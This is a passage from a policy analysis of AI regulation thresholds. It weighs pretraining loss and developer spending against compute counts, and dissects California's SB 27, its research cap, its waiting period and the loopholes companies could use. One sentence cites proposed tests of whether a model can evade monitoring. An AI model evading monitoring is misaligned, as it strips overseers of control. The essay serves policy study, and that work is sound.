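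The test text also has to be chosen neutrally. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could easily produce a shared test set. Developers might train on it, by accident or on purpose, but a model that had memorised the test would have a lower loss and so seem closer to the limit. They would have more reason to train on too little text of the kind in the test. A test that covered code, prose and other material would discourage this.

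Loss cannot fall to zero, because even a perfect predictor couldn't know which name a programmer will choose for a variable. The lowest achievable loss, or floor, is unknown, which makes it hard to tell what a given drop means. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 eliminates half of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.30, the same fall eliminates only 17%. Nobody has a reliable way to translate either drop into an ability such as breaking into a network. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting AI development, remarked that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

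Larsen and colleagues reply that these gaps matter only for deciding when to impose a limit, and that AI development should slow down now. This persuades people who already agree that AI is advancing too fast. A regulator who wanted to act only when a model became dangerous would still need direct tests of what it can do.

Under nearly every proposal to slow AI, unused training methods would accumulate and could weaken the limit. If training methods kept improving sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for recent years, a company that waited a year and then ignored the limit could in effect train with six times its former compute. A rival that had never accepted the limit could also get the methods through theft or leaks. Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay would still be worthwhile if developers used it well and lifted the limit gradually. They would prefer a version that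 also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool and wants laboratories to share their loss figures, but he would not make loss the main limit. He prefers to combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. The measure of research speedup concerns what a company does with all its models, computers and staff, which no property of a single model captures.

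### Regulating companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that regulators should focus on the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, and that a company's spending on AI research could determine whether the rules cover it. Many decisions that affect safety, such as how to protect trade secrets or who may use an unfinished model, apply to the whole company rather than to a single model.

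A rule for companies would also avoid several problems with counting operations. A regulator wouldn't have to decide whether a teacher model's compute counts toward its student's total, or whether a prototype and a commercial product are the same model. The prototype that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach would be covered because OpenAI built it. Radiation licensing is loosely similar, since a licence binds the operator of a site and sets conditions on everything it does there.

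A spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell, which the revenue tests in existing state laws miss.

The main argument against the approach is that a small company can build a dangerous model. At the rental prices used earlier for Nvidia chips, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, so a company with $100 million could afford seven such runs. It could spend much less by starting from a large model that someone else has released. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* was sceptical of thresholds based on general features of a developer, such as headcount, because a small team can have a large effect in AI. The approach could also cover a large company that spends heavily on translation or advertising models that pose little danger.

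How much these errors matter depends on what the rule requires. A duty to report how a company uses AI in its own research makes sense mainly for companies with large research programmes, and missing a small company does little harm. A rule against releasing models that help people make weapons should apply to everyone, because the company's size doesn't change what the weapon can do.

### California's SB 27

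Senator Josh Becker's bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines a spending test with a compute test. It would regulate any "very large frontier developer". *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

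Two hypothetical companies illustrate what each test does. Alder has a large research programme but designs its models to train efficiently. Birch is a startup that has trained one fairly large model, mainly to find software flaws.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on AI research | $3 billion | $120 million |
| Largest model | 8 × 10^24 operations | 2 × 10^25 operations |
| Passes $1 billion | Yes | No |
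| Passes 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Covered by SB 27 | No | No |

SB 27 requires both tests to be met, so it would cover neither Alder, which meets only the spending test, nor Birch, which meets only the compute test. Birch's exclusion is probably intentional, because the bill aims to slow research at the largest companies, and a separate bill introduced the same day, AB 1, would put Birch's model under California's safety rules. AB 1 would not cover Alder either.

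The bill might not cover Alder even if the company trained a larger model. Lifland and colleagues read the bill as counting only research on models above 10^25 operations towards the $1 billion. If Alder spent $300 million of its $3 billion budget on one model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, it would meet the compute threshold, but only the $300 million would count as spending. The bill would cover Alder only if it spent more than $1 billion of its budget on models above 10^25 operations.

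A covered developer would face two main restrictions from 1 April 2027. The bill would cap the share of computing power the developer may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. It would also impose a waiting period that starts when the parameters of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations last changed. During the wait, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier research or improve its training methods. Faisal reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar voluntary delay. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

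From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum amount of compute for safety work. Covered developers would have to publish regular reports on what their models can do, how they divide their computing power and how much employees say AI speeds up their work.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project. They think that, quite optimistically, it could delay dangerous developments by about a year. Their main criticism is that companies could avoid the waiting period by doing their research with models below the 10^25 threshold. They argue that a new model just under the threshold may already be better than the older, larger models a company could use after waiting several months.

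Whether the new model would be better depends on the size of the older model and on how quickly methods improve. At a sixfold yearly gain, six months of progress multiplies effective compute by √6, or about 2.4. A new model at 10^25 operations would then match a six-month-old one at 2.4 × 10^25, but a six-month-old model at 10^26 would still be well ahead of it. The objection is much stronger if progress has accelerated since Ho and colleagues made their estimate, or if the best older models are not far above the line. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations makes the second condition more plausible. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

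They also think companies could manipulate the research cap, because the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company has two groups of chips, each able to perform 100 units of 16-bit operations a day. The older chips perform twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time, and the newer ones 4.4 times as many. If the company uses the older chips for research and the newer ones to serve customers, the share of its computing power that goes to research depends on which kind of operation it counts:

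| Count used | Research | Customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 8-bit operations | 200 | 440 | 31% |

Under a hypothetical cap of 40%, the company could comply by changing how it counts, without changing its research. A company with only one kind of chip wouldn't have that choice.

Startups could use a covered company's newest models for AI research without a waiting period and without drawing on the company's research allowance. The company might then obtain the results through a contract or by taking over the startup. Lifland and colleagues also consider enforcement slow, since independent checks on how companies report their compute would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. The daily fine for each violation could reach $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but only the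 attorney general could seek it.

Mowshowitz also endorses the bill, but says he would have rejected one like it a year earlier because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks AI could be improving itself with little human help within a year, and that the danger of waiting is greater. He reports that one OpenAI employee, going by what he has heard of SB 27, supports it, while another likes some provisions but worries about capping research as a fraction of compute. The bill's sponsors include Attorney General Rob Bonta.

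### Loss and spending under the five conditions

Neither pretraining loss nor developer spending has a critical value at which a new cause of harm begins. Loss has a weak claim on grounds of *mechanism*, because Pachocki links particular losses to bursts of ability, which no one has done for 10^25 operations. But he makes these links only after the abilities appear, and he cannot say what will appear at a loss of 0.70. Spending has no such claim, because nothing changes in a model when its developer spends its billionth dollar.

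Pretraining loss ranks pretrained models sensibly, at least within one company. That ranking no longer holds once later training begins, as the scores of GPT-4.5 and o3 show. Developer spending ranks companies by their resources, and a company can waste a billion dollars or spend it on harmless products.

Pretraining loss has its largest advantage over compute in *stability*. A loss of 0.70 means the same thing for prediction however efficiently a model was pretrained, so regulators would not have to lower the limit as pretraining became more efficient. But Ivanov's estimate suggests that models at a fixed loss still gain 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, about half the overall rate, so the critical value drifts. A spending threshold drifts too. As training becomes cheaper, a company can do more with $900 million each year without coming under SB 27, while rising salaries could push another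 company over the threshold without any increase in its research.

*Separation* in loss varies with the period. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses within about 0.002 of each other, so a threshold set among them would have divided models with nearly the same base. Models from 2026 are further apart because loss has been falling faster. Spending probably has a wider gap around its threshold, since few companies can afford to spend $1 billion a year on frontier research and the leading ones spend far more. SB 27 counts only part of the research budget, which narrows that gap and gives companies some control over which side of the threshold they fall on.

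Accountants can check spending more easily than outsiders can check compute or loss, and they can do it before a company releases anything. But the figure covers the past 12 months, so a new, well-funded laboratory could work for most of a year before it met the threshold. Loss is harder to measure than spending. Developers can forecast it before a run but can measure it only during or after pretraining, when the public almost never has access to a leading company's model. Until independent evaluators have that access and a shared test, a limit on loss would depend on each company's measurements of its own code.
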